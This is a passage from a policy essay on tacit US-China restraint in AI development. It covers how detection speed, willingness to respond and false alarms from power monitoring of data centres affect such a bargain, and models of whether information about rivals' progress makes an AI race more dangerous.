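Speed also matters because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, a cheater may finish arming before anyone stops it, which lets it bargain from a stronger position. The AI equivalent is a finished model whose owner has already made copies. By then, as Daley observes, detection no longer serves as a warning. A monitor that spots a forbidden training run in its first week is therefore far more useful than one that proves the violation a year later.

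Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If the United States had a 60% chance of detecting cheating but only a 50% chance of responding once it did, a cheater would face a 30% risk of punishment, which is too low at d = 0.7. A quiet bargain might make a response less likely, because officials who wanted to punish a violation would have to explain a promise the public had never heard of.

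However, discovering one violation does not necessarily end an agreement. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, argues that people often misunderstand how violations affect agreements. The United States kept observing SALT II for years while accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it. An agreement that survives small violations may last longer, but it also gives each side more reason to attempt them.

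### How long before a false alarm ends it?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a monitor can miss cheating but never accuses an honest country. Real monitors can make both mistakes, because a sudden rise in electricity use might come from a secret training run or from a popular new app.

If honest governments face a chance f of a false alarm in each period, and every alarm ends the bargain, the bargain lasts 1/f periods on average. At a 5% chance per quarter, that is about five years. The risk grows with the number of sites. If each of 100 data centres has only a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm in a month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is nearly 10%, and the bargain lasts less than a year on average.

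False alarms also make cheating more tempting, because a government that expects the deal to collapse anyway has less to lose. With the payoffs above, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises by twice the false alarm rate (2f). At d = 0.9, a 5% false alarm rate raises it from 11% to 21%. A government could catch more cheaters by treating weaker evidence as proof, but it would also accuse honest rivals more often.

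Nobody knows what the false-alarm rate, f, would be for AI. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Until someone measures this, a government would be unwise to end an agreement on the basis of electricity data alone.

The best remedy is to investigate before punishing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government with ambiguous evidence could ask for an explanation, then request a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the suspect computers. If these steps cleared up nine out of ten false alarms in the example with 100 data centres, the bargain would last almost nine years on average.

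A purely tacit bargain cannot easily use this remedy. An official who asked why a data centre had grown would be admitting that there was an understanding about such facilities, and the other side might deny it. Officials could ask through the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September, provided the other side answered. Two governments that wanted tacit restraint to last would therefore have good reason to start discussing it, even if they never wrote anything down.

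### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Checking whether a rival is showing restraint may also reveal how much progress it has made, which can change how a government behaves in a race. During the Second World War, American leaders did not know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Better information might have slowed that race.

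However, in "Racing to the Precipice", a well-known model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information about rivals increased the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a competitor can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs too. Armstrong and colleagues compared competitors who knew nobody's ability, only their own, or everyone's. Competitors who learned that they were close took bigger risks to get ahead.

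Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this result depends on how decisive a small lead is. The best performer always won in the earlier model, but their model lets luck play a part. If one country's project is half a point ahead on the model's scale, it might win 62% of the time when luck matters a lot and 99% of the time when performance decides nearly everything.

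In this model, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while countries that learn they are close cut back on safety to win. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead is highly decisive, so in most cases public knowledge of each side's abilities is safer, on average, than each side knowing only its own. But that average covers many possible races, and the United States and China already know they are fairly close. If their leaders also think a lead of a few months could be decisive, the model suggests that precise comparisons could make them less careful.

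The risk also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work in which a wider gap reduces risk between less hostile rivals but increases it between bitter ones.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence, from a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. This is only a hint about how governments would act, because a national government has advisers, laws and far more at stake than a participant in an experiment. But it is a reason to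 be careful about telling a country that it is losing.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because both countries gain from continuing it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large.

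Under a formal agreement, a neutral body of the kind Carnegie and Carson propose could confirm that both countries had kept to a limit without revealing which was ahead. Governments relying on tacit restraint have no such body and have to collect their own intelligence. An agency looking for a forbidden training run will also report how well the rival is doing.
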